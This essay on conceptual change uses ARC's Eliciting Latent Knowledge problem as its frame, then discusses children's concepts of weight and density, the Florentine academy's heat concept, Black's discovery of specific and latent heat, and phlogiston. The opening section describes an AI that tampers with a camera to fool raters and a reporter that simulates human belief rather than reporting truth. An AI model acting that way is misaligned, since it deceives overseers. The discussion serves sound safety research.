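# Conceptual change and the translation of machine concepts into human ones

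## Asking a machine what it believes in human terms

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts a person or community thinks with, rather than in the beliefs they state using those concepts. Historians of science have studied it in the theories of past experimenters, and developmental psychologists have studied it in children who are developing an adult understanding of matter or living things. AI safety researchers face a related question because a machine learning system builds its own model of the world to do its task, and nobody chooses the concepts it uses. If those concepts differ from human ones, anyone who wants to know what the system believes needs a translation, and it is an open question whether a faithful one exists.

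The Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI systems safe, called the practical side of this question "eliciting latent knowledge" and gave a worked example. In the paper of that title, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that are represented in its internal computation but missing from its ordinary output.

### The diamond and the camera

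"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to work the actuators, so an AI does it for them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video gets a high predicted rating.

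The search favours actions that produce good-looking footage. An action sequence too complicated for any person to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the raters would approve because the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than a capable system finds ways around them.

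"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that it has no formal definition of knowledge, and relies on an argument from prediction to claim that the predictor "knows" about the theft. Once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage looks as it does because of the tampering. A predictor that still gets the footage right must contain some feature that varies with the tampering, and its forecasts would be worse without that feature. The owners lack a way to ask the predictor about the theft.

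The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation but answers questions in ordinary language. People can grade its answers only when they understand the plan in question, so they train it on simple plans, such as those of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot. They hope it will also answer honestly about plans they do not understand.

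### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Fixing the values of some nodes yields probabilities for the rest. They grant that a real model would be far messier, but argue that a training method should at least work in a case this simple.

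The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate node for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches these nodes for the diamond, checks which human value covers its location and sets the human node to that value. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and sets the same human node to match.

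Let *z* be the state of the predictor's net, *v* the video and *a* the actions. The direct translator computes *f*(*z*), where *f* maps the predictor's nodes to human ones. The human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*), where *H* is the inference a person would make from what is on the screen. The training questions are exactly those on which people can tell what happened, so *f*(*z*) and *H*(*v*, *a*) give the same answer to all of them. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If anything, the data favour the simulator, because the labels come from people. When a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator copies it, while the translator gives the right answer and is marked wrong. The two reporters differ only when a plan fools people watching the video, which is when the owners need the answer.

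Christiano and colleagues try several ways to break the tie with better data. One is to have the person who plans the tampering also supply the label, since a planner knows what an onlooker misses. A reporter that simulates the onlooker then gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts, checking every software flaw a human planner could have thought of, does no worse than the direct translator on this data. It still misses an attack that exploits physics unknown to any human. Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more science. But gradient descent, the procedure that built the predictor by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, may still pick up regularities with less computation than it would take to explain them to people. A last proposal is to search directly for the net with which people would predict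 best. This raises a different difficulty, because the best predictive net may contain no node for diamonds or robbers.

### Mismatched ontologies

An ontology, as AI researchers use the word, is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. A mismatch arises when the machine's model captures features of reality that the human model lacks, even after people have had as much help as the available computation allows.

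The standard example of a mismatch between human and machine concepts comes from physics, where people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the machine's model uses atoms and the void. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but think the situation is unlikely, and they suspect that if it did arise, a translation would be comparatively easy to find. A machine might also work at a higher level than people do, making long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messier mismatches that fit neither description, in which a person would not recognise the machine's distinctions as abstractions of any kind. In 2021 they cited large language models as evidence that this could happen, because they saw some structures inside these models that people could recognise and much that people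 could not.

The size of the mismatch also affects which reporter training is likely to produce. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while its dictionary between the two nets is simpler than the simulator's model of human reasoning. The dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the dictionary entry for "person" may be short. If it works with molecules, then atoms, then fields, the entry may lengthen at each step while the human model stays the same size. With a large enough mismatch, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two and the penalty starts to favour it. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents it as more promising because a direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor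 has already done.

### The assumption that a correct translation exists

All of this presupposes that there is something for the direct translator to get right. Christiano and colleagues present this as an intuition, saying in the main text that they expect each human node to correspond to some function of the predictor's net. In a footnote they concede that they cannot specify precisely what these functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". They offer an informal argument instead of a proof. The predictor's net forecasts well, so what they call a "real" correspondence must link it to the world. The human net also forecasts well, so it must have such a link too. Direct translation joins the two links, from the machine's net to reality and from reality to the human net.

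The Alignment Research Center repeated the assumption in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to work on the problem. It imagined that both nets reflect one underlying reality and "that there is a way to map between them", but added that it did not know how to do the mapping. Entrants could take the existence of the map for granted and look for a training method that would prefer it. The organisation received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with no prize above $20,000, although it had offered up to $50,000.

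The two-part picture is weaker than it looks, because two models can each track the world well enough to predict it and still divide it up differently. A path from a node in one model, through reality, to the other model may then not lead to any single node. A successful forecast shows that a model is connected to the world somewhere, but not that each of its terms picks out something the other model could also pick out.

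This gap does little harm to the work of Christiano and colleagues. They look for one clear case in which a proposed training strategy fails, so they need only cases where the right translation is obvious. If someone solved those, they could move on to cases where it was unclear what the reporter should do. They also restrict their aim to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. One of their examples falls just outside this limit. In it, an AI's model attributes influenza to viruses, while its human overseers attribute it to miasma, the bad air of older medicine. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the human concept does not support unambiguous statements. They write that how the AI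 ought to reply is a philosophical problem, not one for machine learning.

Scholars of conceptual change have studied cases in which two parties modelled the same part of the world, each with some success. They have examined both sets of concepts closely enough to ask whether one translates into the other. We can use these cases to test the assumption that a correct translation exists, at least where both parties are human.

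### Different beliefs and different concepts

Such a test depends on the distinction between concepts and beliefs, which everyday talk blurs. A concept is a unit of thought, roughly what one word expresses, which a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences. A belief is something the person takes to be true, and it has concepts as its parts, so nobody can believe that whales are mammals without concepts of whales and mammals. In the Bayes-net picture, a node plays the role of a concept, the probabilities on its values are beliefs, and the ontology is the full set of nodes and the relations among them. Two people who share a node but assign different probabilities to its values disagree, and evidence may settle the matter. If one of them lacks the node, that person has no belief for the other's claim to contradict.

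*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) opens with an example. Carey, a developmental psychologist, had argued in a talk that preschool children have a different concept of a baby from that of adults. A listener, Barbara Dosher, doubted it and asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons had baby pigeons. He said sure, and that dogs had baby dogs, cows had baby cows and cats had baby cats. When she asked whether worms had baby worms, he thought for a long time and said no, "worms have short worms."

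He explained that babies were small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and needed the bigger ones to look after them. Baby birds cannot fly, and baby people cannot talk, walk or use the toilet. Carey interprets his idea as being that worms do so little at any size that a small one can't be less capable than a large one. When his mother pressed him, he agreed that people could call short worms babies, but said they could just as well call small rocks babies too.

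Carey is cautious about this evidence, because a child with the adult concept of a baby and some odd beliefs about worms might also deny that worms have babies. The boy's reasons suggest that he was not just missing a fact about worms. He judged by helplessness, which adults do not use to decide whether something is the young of its species, and his remark about rocks suggests that he did not consider reproduction. Still, he was one boy, and Carey holds that only an analysis of the whole surrounding set of concepts and beliefs can decide such a case. She also points out that if worms had not come up, his mother would not have realised that he meant something different from her when he said that dogs have baby dogs.

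Carey illustrates her analysis with the word "alive". Children under six or seven commonly tell interviewers that the sun, the wind, a car or a bicycle is alive. When interviewers asked preschool children for examples of things that are *not* alive, the children offered George Washington, "my grandfather", monsters and fairies, but not tables or chairs. In 1940 the psychologists Russell and Dennis asked children whether a car was "alive or dead", a nonsensical choice to an adult, and got answers indistinguishable from those in the usual interview. Carey concludes that these children have a single concept where adults have two, dead and inanimate. On this account, a child who calls the sun alive cannot yet entertain the adult's question, and so is not answering it wrongly.

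Carey treats conceptual difference as a matter of degree. At the far end is local incommensurability, in which a cluster of interdefined terms resists translation while most other terms can be translated. She took that idea from the history of science, where Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists before and after certain changes of theory speak languages that do not fully translate into each other. One of his examples is phlogiston, a "principle" that burning bodies supposedly gave off and that has no counterpart in modern chemistry. Marianne Wiser and Carey later examined the seventeenth-century experimenters of the Academy of Florence, the first group to study heat systematically. A second tradition, in developmental psychology, goes back to Jean Piaget, who described in 1929 how young children attribute life to the sun and the wind. It includes work by Carol Smith, Carey and Wiser on how children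 think about weight and density. Carey and Wiser have thus studied both historical texts and children, but only a psychologist can ask further questions when an answer is puzzling, because a historian is limited to the texts that survive.

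## Two documented cases: weight and density, heat and temperature

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested whether children pass through a stage in which they have one concept where adults have two, weight and density. They questioned 78 children aged 3 to 9 from schools and nurseries in and near Cambridge, Massachusetts, and could follow up an answer by handing the child another object and asking again. Two years earlier, in *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, Wiser and Carey had argued that the experimenters of seventeenth-century Florence had one concept where later physicists have heat and temperature.

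Both studies concern differentiation, in which two or more concepts with separate roles replace a single concept. (Concepts can also merge, and a simple property can turn out to be a relation.) An undifferentiated concept unites components that a later theory assigns to different concepts. Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder had described children's early concepts of quantity as vague, fused wholes, different in kind from adult concepts. Smith and colleagues instead follow Kuhn, who held that an undifferentiated concept is as orderly as any other and works well within its own theory, causing problems only when people apply it to certain cases in the world.

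One could object to Kuhn's view that if the components are already distinct, there were two concepts all along, and people later learned more about each. Smith and colleagues answer that the number of concepts depends on how people use the components. Joseph Black, the eighteenth-century chemist who separated heat from temperature, used heat to explain some phenomena and temperature to explain others, and he had laws relating the two. According to Wiser and Carey, the Florentines neither divided their explanations this way nor had such laws.

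### What a single word leaves open

Carey objects to the inference, often drawn from a past community's vocabulary, that it had one concept where we have two, because several states of mind could lie behind a single word such as "hot". The speakers might have one concept that fuses heat and temperature, or a concept of temperature and none of heat. They might also have both concepts but falsely believe that the two quantities always go together, so that a fixed amount of heat added to a fixed mass always produces the same rise in temperature. A writer with that belief could substitute either quantity for the other, and his text would look to us as if he had never told them apart.

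Present-day English has the same gap between words and concepts. An adult may call a suitcase heavy because it is hard to lift, and call lead heavy because a small piece of it weighs a lot. Many adults could explain the difference, even though they use the same adjective for both.

Smith and colleagues therefore look at how a person uses the components across many situations. If the person has one undifferentiated concept, there should be no kind of situation in which they systematically apply one component without the other. In some situations the person should apply both to the same question unsystematically, which will look like confusion to someone who has the later concepts. The person should have no generalisation that involves only one of the components, and no belief about how the two are related, because believing that one thing varies with another requires a concept of each.

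If children instead lack the concept of density, they should never consider an object's size when judging how heavy it is. If they have concepts of both weight and density but think the two are perfectly correlated, they should use each one by itself when the situation allows it and rely on the correlation when it does not. No single question can distinguish these cases, so each child took six tasks over several sessions, then a further set of problems about size and weight.

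### Size and weight

The study began with a simpler pair of concepts, size and weight. Piaget and Inhelder had found children who thought that popcorn got heavier when it popped, and who expected a wax ball and a clay ball of the same size to weigh the same. These children could have had a single concept of size and weight, or they could equally have had both concepts and used size as a guide to weight. Smith and colleagues note that Piaget and Inhelder described them both ways.

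To find out, the experimenters gave each child eight cubes, one at a time. In one task the child predicted whether the cube would fit into a plastic box and touch a penny at the bottom, and in another whether it would collapse a foam rubber bridge and squash a toy alligator underneath. Some of the cubes were critical items, for which a child judging by size would give a different answer from one judging by weight. A small steel cube weighed 440 g, for instance, and a large Styrofoam one 42 g. A child with a fused concept should do worse on the critical items than on cubes that were large and heavy or small and light. Two verbal tasks followed, in which the child held a pair of cylinders and said whether one was larger, or heavier, than the other.

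Children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They found weight harder, and only 31 of the 78 got every bridge prediction right. But the error rate on the bridge was 10% for critical items and 14% for the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if children had a single fused concept of size and weight. Most errors came from children who drew the line between heavy and light cubes in a slightly different place. In 89% of the errors on the verbal weight task, children called two cylinders equally heavy when they were not, and these errors were common whether or not size and weight conflicted. No child let size affect judgments of weight and weight affect judgments of size across all four tasks. Smith and colleagues conclude that even 3-year-olds have separate concepts of size and weight.

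They then repeated the Piagetian problem with steel and aluminium. The child saw same-sized pieces of steel and aluminium on a balance, with the steel side down, and the pieces stayed there as a reminder. The child then chose, from three pieces of one metal, the one that would weigh the same as a target piece of the other. The 3- to 7-year-olds chose the piece of the same size far more often than chance. They used size as a rough clue when they could not lift the objects, but they already had a separate way of judging weight. When the experimenters let them lift the objects at the start of the session, at least half the children at every age did so before giving any answer. With wax and clay, 78% lifted first and only 13% predicted from size. The same-size choices alone therefore do not show that the children believed weight follows size exactly.

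### Steel blocks and aluminium blocks

Weight and density gave a different result. Smith and colleagues counted a child as having a concept of density if the child understood that comparing materials calls for a different sense of "heavy" from comparing objects, namely heavy for its size. They did not ask children to calculate anything. This sense of "heavy" could easily slip into a concept of weight, because heaviness always involves a standard of comparison, as when someone calls a telephone heavy for a telephone or a box heavy for a child, and an object's size can be another standard.

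In the main task, the child first learned to sort pieces of metal into a steel family and an aluminium family. Most of the practice pieces were covered in yellow paper, so the child had to sort them by feel. The child then received ten new covered blocks, one at a time. The aluminium ones weighed 21, 54, 164, 263 and 300 g, and the steel ones 72, 148, 441, 715 and 850 g. The critical items were the two lightest steel blocks and the two heaviest aluminium ones.

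The 263 g aluminium block is plainly heavier in the hand than the 148 g steel one, and adults rated it about one and a half times as heavy. It is also about five times as large. A steel block of the same dimensions weighed 715 g, so 263 g is light for that size. An aluminium block with the dimensions of the small steel one weighed 54 g, so 148 g is heavy for that size. The density of steel is about 8 grams per cubic centimetre, and that of aluminium is a little under 3. A child who judges by heaviness for size puts both blocks in the right family, while a child who judges by weight alone, with a cutoff of 200 g for example, puts both in the wrong one.

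If the same child set the cut-off at 400 g, the aluminium block would end up in the right family for the wrong reason. Smith and colleagues therefore classified the whole series of ten answers. They counted a series as a weight pattern if a single cut-off could produce it, and as a density pattern if every answer was correct or the only mistake was on a non-critical block. The informative series were mixed and fit neither pattern. In one example, a child correctly put the 72 g steel block in the steel family and the 263 g aluminium block in the aluminium family, but wrongly put the 148 g steel block with the aluminium and the 300 g aluminium block with the steel. No weight cut-off can put 72 g with the steel and 148 g with the aluminium, so this child must have allowed for size at least once.

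Two further tasks used the same idea. In the forced choice, the child held a large aluminium block and a small steel one together and said which was steel. In the verbal density task, the child held pairs of uncovered wood, aluminium and brass cylinders and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". For each age, the table gives the percentage of children who showed each pattern in the sorting task, the percentage who showed a perfect density pattern in the verbal task, and the percentage whose answers across all three tasks Smith and colleagues took to indicate an undifferentiated concept. Where the sorting percentages add up to less than 100%, the difference is due to rounding or to children with no classifiable pattern.

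| Age | Children | Sorting by weight | Sorting mixed | Sorting by density | Verbal task by density | Undifferentiated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 18 | 61% | 33% | 0% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 18 | 28% | 50% | 22% | 0% | 83% |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0% | 58% | 42% | 33% | 75% |
| 8–9 | 12 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 33% |

Half of the 3- and 4-year-olds gave no sign of taking size into account, despite the training. Smith and colleagues conclude that children at this stage have no concept of density. Most children between 5 and 7 took size into account only some of the time. By 8 or 9, three-quarters answered the verbal task perfectly, but only a third got both forced-choice pairs right. On their account, children start with a plain concept of felt weight, and the undifferentiated concept is a middle stage. Earlier developmental theories had placed the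 undifferentiated concept at the beginning.

Children with mixed patterns sorted critical blocks more accurately when they had recently handled a block of similar size and different metal, which showed how heavy a block of that size could be. Such a block had come up on average 1.8 items before the critical blocks they sorted correctly, and 3.1 items before the ones they got wrong. For children with pure weight patterns the gaps were 2.4 and 2.5 items, so a recent contrast made no difference. This pattern is evidence against the idea that mixed answers are just noise from children who judge by weight and sometimes guess.

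Alternatively, these children may have understood density but been unable to correct for size accurately by feel. If so, they should have done better on the verbal task, where they could see the materials and had already felt that brass was heavier than aluminium of the same size. Among the 8- and 9-year-olds, 75% performed perfectly on the verbal task, compared with 33% on the forced choice. The younger children did no better on the verbal task, and mostly judged by the weight of the object in the hand.

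The evidence that density intrudes on judgements of weight is the weakest part of the case. When asked which cylinder was heavier, most children answered by weight alone, which by the first test for an undifferentiated concept should be evidence that they have two concepts. Smith and colleagues reply that holding an object in each hand makes the difference in felt weight hard to ignore. Eleven children did show signs of density in their weight answers, and eight of these also had an undifferentiated pattern on the density tasks. Seven of the eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. This fits the idea that whichever component has recently been prominent determines the answer, but eight children is a small sample for this half of the argument.

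### Why the two senses of "heavy" stay together

Smith and colleagues also interviewed 32 of the children about a concept related to weight, the material things are made of. Nearly all knew that a paper cup cut into pieces is still paper but no longer a cup. They differed on what makes something paper. Many younger children mentioned only what they could see or feel in the pieces, while older ones tended to give a principle, such as that cutting does not change the material.

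A second interview, about weight, showed a larger difference. Three-quarters of the 4- to 6-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighed nothing, citing how it felt or how light the material was. Three-quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds said it weighed a tiny bit, because "everything has to weigh something". When the experimenters repeatedly halved a ball of clay and a lighter ball of playdough, half of the 8- and 9-year-olds maintained that the clay would always weigh more, however small the pieces, but no 4-year-old did.

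These answers help explain why a child might never need two concepts. To an adult, a speck of steel is as dense as a girder. A child who thinks of weight as what one feels in the hand has no reason to consider the weight of a speck. To that child, "steel is heavy" means that steel objects are heavy, much as tables are, so the ordinary concept of weight is enough. Smith and colleagues suggest that experience alone may not reveal the mistake, since the steel things a child meets are usually heavy and the Styrofoam things light. They think separating weight from density also depends on a new idea of matter, as something that makes up an object all the way through and has weight in every part. They offer no theory of how this happens, and the ages at which different children changed their answers about matter and about density did not match exactly.

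### Does the difficulty lie in the child or in the task?

Children went by weight almost twice as often in the forced choice as in the sorting task, although both used the same four critical blocks. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the harder reasoning that a direct comparison requires. In *Situated Naïve Physics*, Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010) go further and argue that a child's answer arises from both the immediate task and the child's history, and that experimenters should not infer a stable misconception from it.

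They made ten painted cubes filled with varying amounts of lead, so that some would float (0.5 grams per cubic centimetre) and some would sink (2 grams per cubic centimetre). Weight and size varied in small steps across the set, but density took only these two values. Participants picked up the cubes and predicted which would sink, but never saw one in water. In the first experiment, with 58 children aged 2 to 9 and 21 adults, participants were correct 75% of the time when they judged the cubes singly and 66% when they judged the same cubes in pairs where weight was uninformative or misleading. The difference was reliable from age 6 upwards, including in adults.

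Younger children had also done poorly with single cubes, perhaps because these came last. A second experiment therefore used only single cubes. Ten 4- and 5-year-olds got 72% right in the first round, where guessing would give 50%. A third experiment showed that pairs are not difficult in themselves. 4- and 5-year-olds placed 80% of the cubes correctly when the heavier cube of a pair was also the denser one, compared with 60% for the same cubes in pairs where weight was no guide.

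The result for adults is the most problematic for Smith and colleagues. Even adults who have separate concepts of weight and density let one interfere with the other when the task is unfavourable, perhaps because older concepts survive beneath newer ones. Interference alone therefore cannot show that a person has a single concept. Kloos and colleagues go further and consider the question of a child's "real" competence unnecessary.

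That goes beyond what their experiments support. If children had an undifferentiated concept, their answers would also change with whatever the task makes prominent, so this sensitivity does not decide between the two accounts. They also did not ask children about materials, or whether Styrofoam weighs anything. In the verbal density task, everyone got the same kind of question and cylinders, but the share of perfect answers rose from none at age 5 to three-quarters at 8 or 9, so something about the children had changed. Kloos and colleagues could call it a change in the child's history, but they would still need to say what the older children had learned. Their experiments do show that it is unsafe to diagnose a concept from one task, and that many children of 4 or 5 can respond to heaviness for size when they judge objects one at a time.

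### Mixing two cups of water

Weight differs from density in the same way heat differs from temperature. Weight and heat are extensive quantities, which means the amount in a whole is the sum of the amounts in its parts. Density and temperature are intensive quantities. They are ratios, and they do not add when things are combined.

Carey illustrates this with water. Pour a cup at 80 degrees Fahrenheit into a cup at 100 degrees, and the heat in the mixture is the sum of the heat in the two cups. The temperature is 90 degrees, not 180. With unequal amounts the mixture settles closer to the temperature of the larger one. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two amounts of water and *T*₁ and *T*₂ their temperatures, the final temperature, leaving aside any heat lost to the surroundings, is

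*T* = (*m*₁*T*₁ + *m*₂*T*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Mixing one cup of water at 80 degrees with three cups at 100 gives water at 95 degrees. The top line of the formula represents heat and the bottom line the amount of water, so temperature is a kind of heat per unit of water. Similarly, density is weight per unit of volume. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes a classroom picture of this relation that shows boxes with dots in them. Adding more boxes with the same number of dots in each raises the total number of dots but not the number per box.

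A concept that fuses an extensive quantity with an intensive one is more than broad or imprecise, because no quantity can both add and average when two bodies come together. Carey remarks that our present theories have no general term covering both heat and temperature, and that from our point of view such a term would have nothing to express.

Carey sent the paper on heat to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Wiser and Carey had written in it that as long as an experimenter mixed only one substance, it did not matter whether he thought heat, temperature, or something with properties of both passed between the portions. McCarthy (1983) replied that this could not be right for unequal amounts. Anyone who has added a little cold water to a lot of hot water knows that it makes hardly any difference, and making sense of this seems to require both kinds of quantity.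 "How then did they manage to remain confused?" he asked. The question was a practical one for him because he thought that all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some extent, so intelligent programs would have to be able to work with confused concepts and amend them when they discovered the confusion.

### The Florentine experimenters

The experimenters were the members of the Accademia del Cimento, a small group that met in Florence between 1657 and 1667 under two Medici brothers, Prince Leopold and the Grand Duke Ferdinand II. According to Fenby's history of heat measurement, *Heat* (1987), Ferdinand had invented the sealed liquid thermometer. Magalotti's *Saggi di naturali esperienze fatte nell’Accademia del cimento* (1667), the academy's published record, describes the instrument, a glass bulb and tube containing alcohol. The makers marked the levels the alcohol reached in snow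 and in summer heat, and divided the interval into 100 parts.

Wiser and Carey reconstructed the model that the Experimenters, as they called themselves, used to interpret their results. In this model, hot and cold bodies are sources that act on other bodies, the recipients, and cold is as active as heat. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes a session at which the members placed a thermometer at a mirror's focus to test whether the mirror reflects the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of burning embers. A modern physicist would explain any cooling by heat leaving the thermometer, but someone who regards ice as a source has good reason to look for rays of cold.

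In the academy's theory, heat had both a causal strength, such as its power to make water boil, and an intensity, or how hot a thing feels. We would assign the first to heat and the second to temperature. The Experimenters had a single variable, the "degree of heat", and related it to mechanical effects such as expansion. Carey reports that the phrase sometimes refers to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat, and a modern reader can tell which only from the context. The Experimenters did not measure the two separately or look for a relation between them. Smith and colleagues applied the same tests to children, and Carey considers the tests strong enough here to attribute one undifferentiated concept to the academy.

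The model also suggests an answer to McCarthy, though Carey does not give it in these terms. A person who thinks of sources and recipients can reason that a large source acts more strongly than a small one, so a little cold water should have little effect. This reasoning uses only one variable, the strength of the source. It does not yield 95 degrees for one cup and three, but nobody will notice that unless they try to predict the temperature of mixtures. Much of the academy's work did not involve such predictions. The members watched lukewarm water boil in a vacuum, measured how water expands on freezing, and weighed hot and cold objects to see whether heat had weight.

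Fenby describes some unpublished trials of 1667 in which members of the academy tried to find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted". They put molten tin into water and measured how far the temperature of the water rose, and they did much the same with hot iron. Fenby calls these the first "calorimetric" measurements known to him, meaning measurements of quantities of heat. The trials fit the view that the academy had a single concept of heat at least as well as the view that it already distinguished a quantity of heat from its degree. For us, the degree of heat that keeps tin melted is a temperature, while the rise in the water depends on how much heat the tin gives up, which depends in turn on how much tin there is. The members measured the one by the other without comment, as we would expect of people with a single concept.

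The members also explained a thermometer's steady reading in sunlight by saying that it gained as much heat as escaped from it. This remark is harder to reconcile with this account because it comes close to separating a flow of heat from the level that the thermometer shows, even if they did nothing further with the idea.

Boschiero, in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, uses unpublished letters and manuscripts to argue that the academicians concentrated on experiments they could interpret in support of their own views of nature. On that evidence, it is risky to attribute one theory of heat and cold to the whole academy. But people can disagree about what heat is while sharing the same concept of its degree, so the dispute does not by itself count against Wiser and Carey. To challenge them on these grounds, a historian would have to find a member who used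 two thermal quantities where the others used one.

### What Black could not explain with one quantity

Joseph Black began lecturing at Glasgow in the 1750s, and two old experiments by the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit set him thinking about heat. In one, Fahrenheit had mixed water and mercury at different temperatures for the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave. Black explained the result with an example in which the water is at 100 degrees and an equal volume of mercury is at 150. If the mercury were water, the mixture would settle at 125 degrees. It settles at 120 instead, so the mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by only 20.

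To someone who treats heat and temperature as a single variable, 10 degrees of heat seem to have disappeared. Black explained that the water had gained exactly the heat that the mercury had lost, and that the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of an equal volume of water. He called this a difference in capacity for heat, and later writers called it specific heat. In modern notation, the heat *Q* that a mass *m* takes up when its temperature rises by Δ*T* is *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, where *c* is the specific heat of the substance. Stating this law requires treating heat and temperature as two separate quantities.

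It also explained a result of George Martine, a Scottish doctor. The accepted view was that the time a substance takes to warm or cool is proportional to its density, so mercury should take 13 or 14 times as long as water. Martine found that mercury changed temperature about twice as fast as water.

In his other experiment, Fahrenheit cooled water below its freezing point while it remained liquid. When someone shook it, part of it froze at once and the temperature jumped to 32 degrees. Black asked where the heat had come from. He also pointed to the familiar fact that snow can take weeks to melt. It draws heat from its surroundings all the while, yet the meltwater is no warmer than the snow. If ice at its melting point needed only a very little more heat to melt completely, as the usual account held, a thaw would turn the winter's snow to water almost at once and cause terrible floods. Black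 called the heat that goes into melting without raising the temperature latent heat.

Fenby describes how Black measured the heat that ice absorbs as it melts. Black hung equal masses of ice and water, both at the freezing point, in a warm room. The water warmed by 14 degrees an hour at first, and the ice took about 10 hours to melt. If both drew heat from the room at the same rate, the ice had absorbed enough to warm an equal mass of water by 140 degrees. As a check, he mixed ice at 32 degrees with an equal mass of boiling water at 212 and got water at 50. The hot water had lost 162 degrees. Only 18 went into warming the melted ice from 32 to 50, so melting accounted for the other 144. The average of the two values is within 2% of the modern one.

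Melting is the clearest example of something a single thermal variable cannot describe. Ice can absorb heat for hours as it melts while its temperature stays constant. Anyone who uses "degree of heat" to mean both heat and temperature would have to say that the degree of heat rises and also stays the same.

### When "temperature" became a quantity

Some people may have begun to separate heat from temperature a generation before Black, but with the wrong law connecting them. Boerhaave, for example, may not have had the Florentine concept. Because a thermometer gives the same reading in all bodies that have stood together for long enough, he concluded that heat spreads equally through space, with as much of it in a cubic foot of feathers as in a cubic foot of gold. Black accused him of confusing the quantity of heat with its intensity. But Boerhaave's conclusion can also be read as a false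 belief about how two quantities are related, namely that equal volumes contain equal heat wherever the thermometer shows the same degree. By the tests that Smith and colleagues use, an explicit belief of that kind is evidence that a person has two concepts.

The word "temperature" long meant a mixture or balance, as of the metals in an alloy or the qualities of a climate, so early uses of it are not evidence of the modern concept. Well into the eighteenth century, people usually wrote that a thermometer showed degrees of heat or cold, or that the liquid in it had risen by so many degrees. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that temperature was at first a qualitative concept. An instrument could order bodies from colder to hotter, but its numbers did not yet stand for equal differences. Sherry credits Black's work, around 1760, with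 making a scale of equal differences possible.

If he is right, Black did more than separate two existing concepts, because the temperature in his laws was partly a new one. Saying that the Florentines fused "heat" with "temperature" would then describe their concept in terms that became available only later. The two cups of water show how closely the new quantities depended on each other. Fenby relates that several eighteenth-century experimenters, including Black, tested their thermometers by mixing equal volumes of hot and cold water. They assumed that the heat of the two portions would even out, and checked whether the new reading fell midway between the first two. Mercury thermometers passed this test, but thermometers using some other liquids would have failed.

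## What makes a translation between two sets of concepts faithful

A historian who reports the Florentines' results in modern English has to find a modern term for "degree of heat". "Temperature" makes sense in one passage but not in another. Whether it is a faithful translation depends on what a translation should preserve, and that question has at least four answers.

A translation keeps reference if each new term picks out the same things in the world as the term it replaces. It keeps truth value if true sentences stay true and false ones stay false. It keeps the speaker's inferences if a reader would conclude from the new sentence what the speaker would have concluded from the old one. It keeps the explanation if the text's reasons for what happens still make sense as reasons in the new words.

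To argue that a correct translation exists, Christiano and colleagues linked each model to reality, which is a matter of reference. They want a direct translator to give true answers. A translation that meets one of these standards may not meet the others, as an example from the history of chemistry shows.

### Phlogiston and the new air

Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* compares the phlogiston theory with the oxygen theory that replaced it in the late eighteenth century. In the phlogiston theory, phlogiston is a "principle", a basic constituent that gives a body certain properties, in this case the ability to burn. Burning wood gives off phlogiston into the air, and a flame in a closed vessel goes out because the air can absorb only a limited amount. A heated metal also gives off phlogiston and turns into a calx, which we would call an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal,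 a source of phlogiston, restores the metal. On this theory, metals are therefore compounds, and calxes are simpler.

Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory reversed all of this. In his theory, burning bodies and heated metals take up oxygen from the air, and metals are elements while their oxides are compounds.

Joseph Priestley, who held the phlogiston theory, heated red calx of mercury with a burning lens and obtained mercury and an unusual air in which things burned better than in common air. He reasoned that the calx must have taken up phlogiston to become a metal, so the new air was air that had lost its phlogiston. It would have room for more, which explained why things burned so well in it. He called it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier learned from him how to make it and later named it oxygen.

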